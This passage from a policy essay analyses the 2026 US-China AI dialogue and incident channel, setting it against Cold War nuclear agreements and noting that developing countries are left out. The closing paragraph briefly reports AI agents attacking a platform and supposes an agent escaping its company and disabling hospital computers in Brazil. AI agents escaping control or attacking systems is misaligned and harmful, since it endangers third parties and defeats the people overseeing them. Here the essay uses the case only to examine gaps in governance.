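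The Chinese account of the leaders' meeting adds that the countries could jointly prevent misuse and that AI must remain under human control (quoted in Lonergan, 2026, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*). Lonergan points out that the dialogue and the channel have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development in either country. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

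They are much easier to agree on than inspections because neither side has to admit foreigners to a laboratory or install the other's hardware. But each side learns only what the other chooses to disclose, just as the IAEA learns only about the facilities that nuclear powers volunteer for inspection.

It isn't clear whether the exchange due by November took place. On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks, and that Trump listed superintelligence, farm products and energy as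 areas for cooperation. Neither Xinhua nor the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne mentions a separate session of the dialogue or an exchange of testing methods. If the leaders' conversation counted as the exchange, the two countries met the deadline.

The accounts of Shenzhen also differ on a more important point. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions involving AI, which would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. In Xinhua's account, Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control but did not mention the military. China has not confirmed the American account.

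### Two powers and everyone else

A bilateral dialogue gives China equal standing with the United States, which the AI Diffusion Rule denied it and an IAEA for AI might not provide. In January 2025, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun counted China among the developing countries held back by Washington. By May 2026, he described China and the United States as "two leading AI powers" that needed to improve the governance of AI together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

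Both descriptions are fair, but in different forums. China speaks for countries that others have shut out when it is at the United Nations, and it is one of only two countries taking part in the meetings in Washington and Shenzhen.

Trump has encouraged the second role. Brookings notes that he has spoken of a "G2" in which the United States and China would lead jointly. Chinese leaders have publicly rejected that label since at least 2009, when Premier Wen Jiabao told Barack Obama that China disagreed with the idea.

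Chinese comment on the new talks has focused more on American motives than on the countries left out. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators argued in July that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared Beijing was pulling ahead, particularly after 28 other countries joined China's AI cooperation organisation. They expected more American restrictions whatever happened at the talks, and more came with the November chip rules. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance was more hopeful, and argued that an official dialogue would influence global AI governance as well as relations between the two countries. Countries outside the talks, such as Brazil or Indonesia, might find that less reassuring.

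Developing countries have made clear, though not in response to this dialogue, that they want AI governed through the UN. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China, declared that international governance of AI must rely on the UN system as an inclusive and representative framework. The vote on the scientific panel suggests the same preference. These governments are unlikely to accept rules that two rivals wrote for them, though they may not object to the rivals warning each other about accidents.

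The United States and the Soviet Union made some nuclear agreements that bound only themselves and others that they asked the rest of the world to join. The hotline they agreed on in June 1963 was of the first kind. Within weeks, they and Britain had negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and invited other countries to sign it. China, which had not yet tested a bomb, denounced the ban as a fraud meant to preserve a monopoly. In August 1967 the Americans and Soviets submitted identical drafts of what became the NPT to a disarmament committee that they chaired jointly. Other countries won some changes, but the two superpowers had already settled the basic division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them.

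So far the September 2026 agreement resembles the hotline. It gives neither country rights that others lack and places no obligations on other countries. It would come closer to the NPT if Washington and Beijing agreed on which models were too dangerous to spread, then made other countries follow that list as a condition of buying chips or using American or Chinese models. China would then be writing rules for other countries together with the United States, as the Soviet Union was in 1967.

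There is a good case for starting with two countries anyway. The two have most of the companies that can train a frontier model, and a convention among more than 190 states could take years to negotiate. Li Yan's idea of small cooperation that drives larger mechanisms would let them begin alone and bring others in later. But the Partial Test Ban and the NPT also began this way, and the countries that joined later had little power to change the terms.

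In practice, the incident channel already leaves out other countries. The platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July has users worldwide. If an agent escaped from an American company and disabled hospital computers in Brazil, the channel would give the United States a way to warn China but not Brazil.
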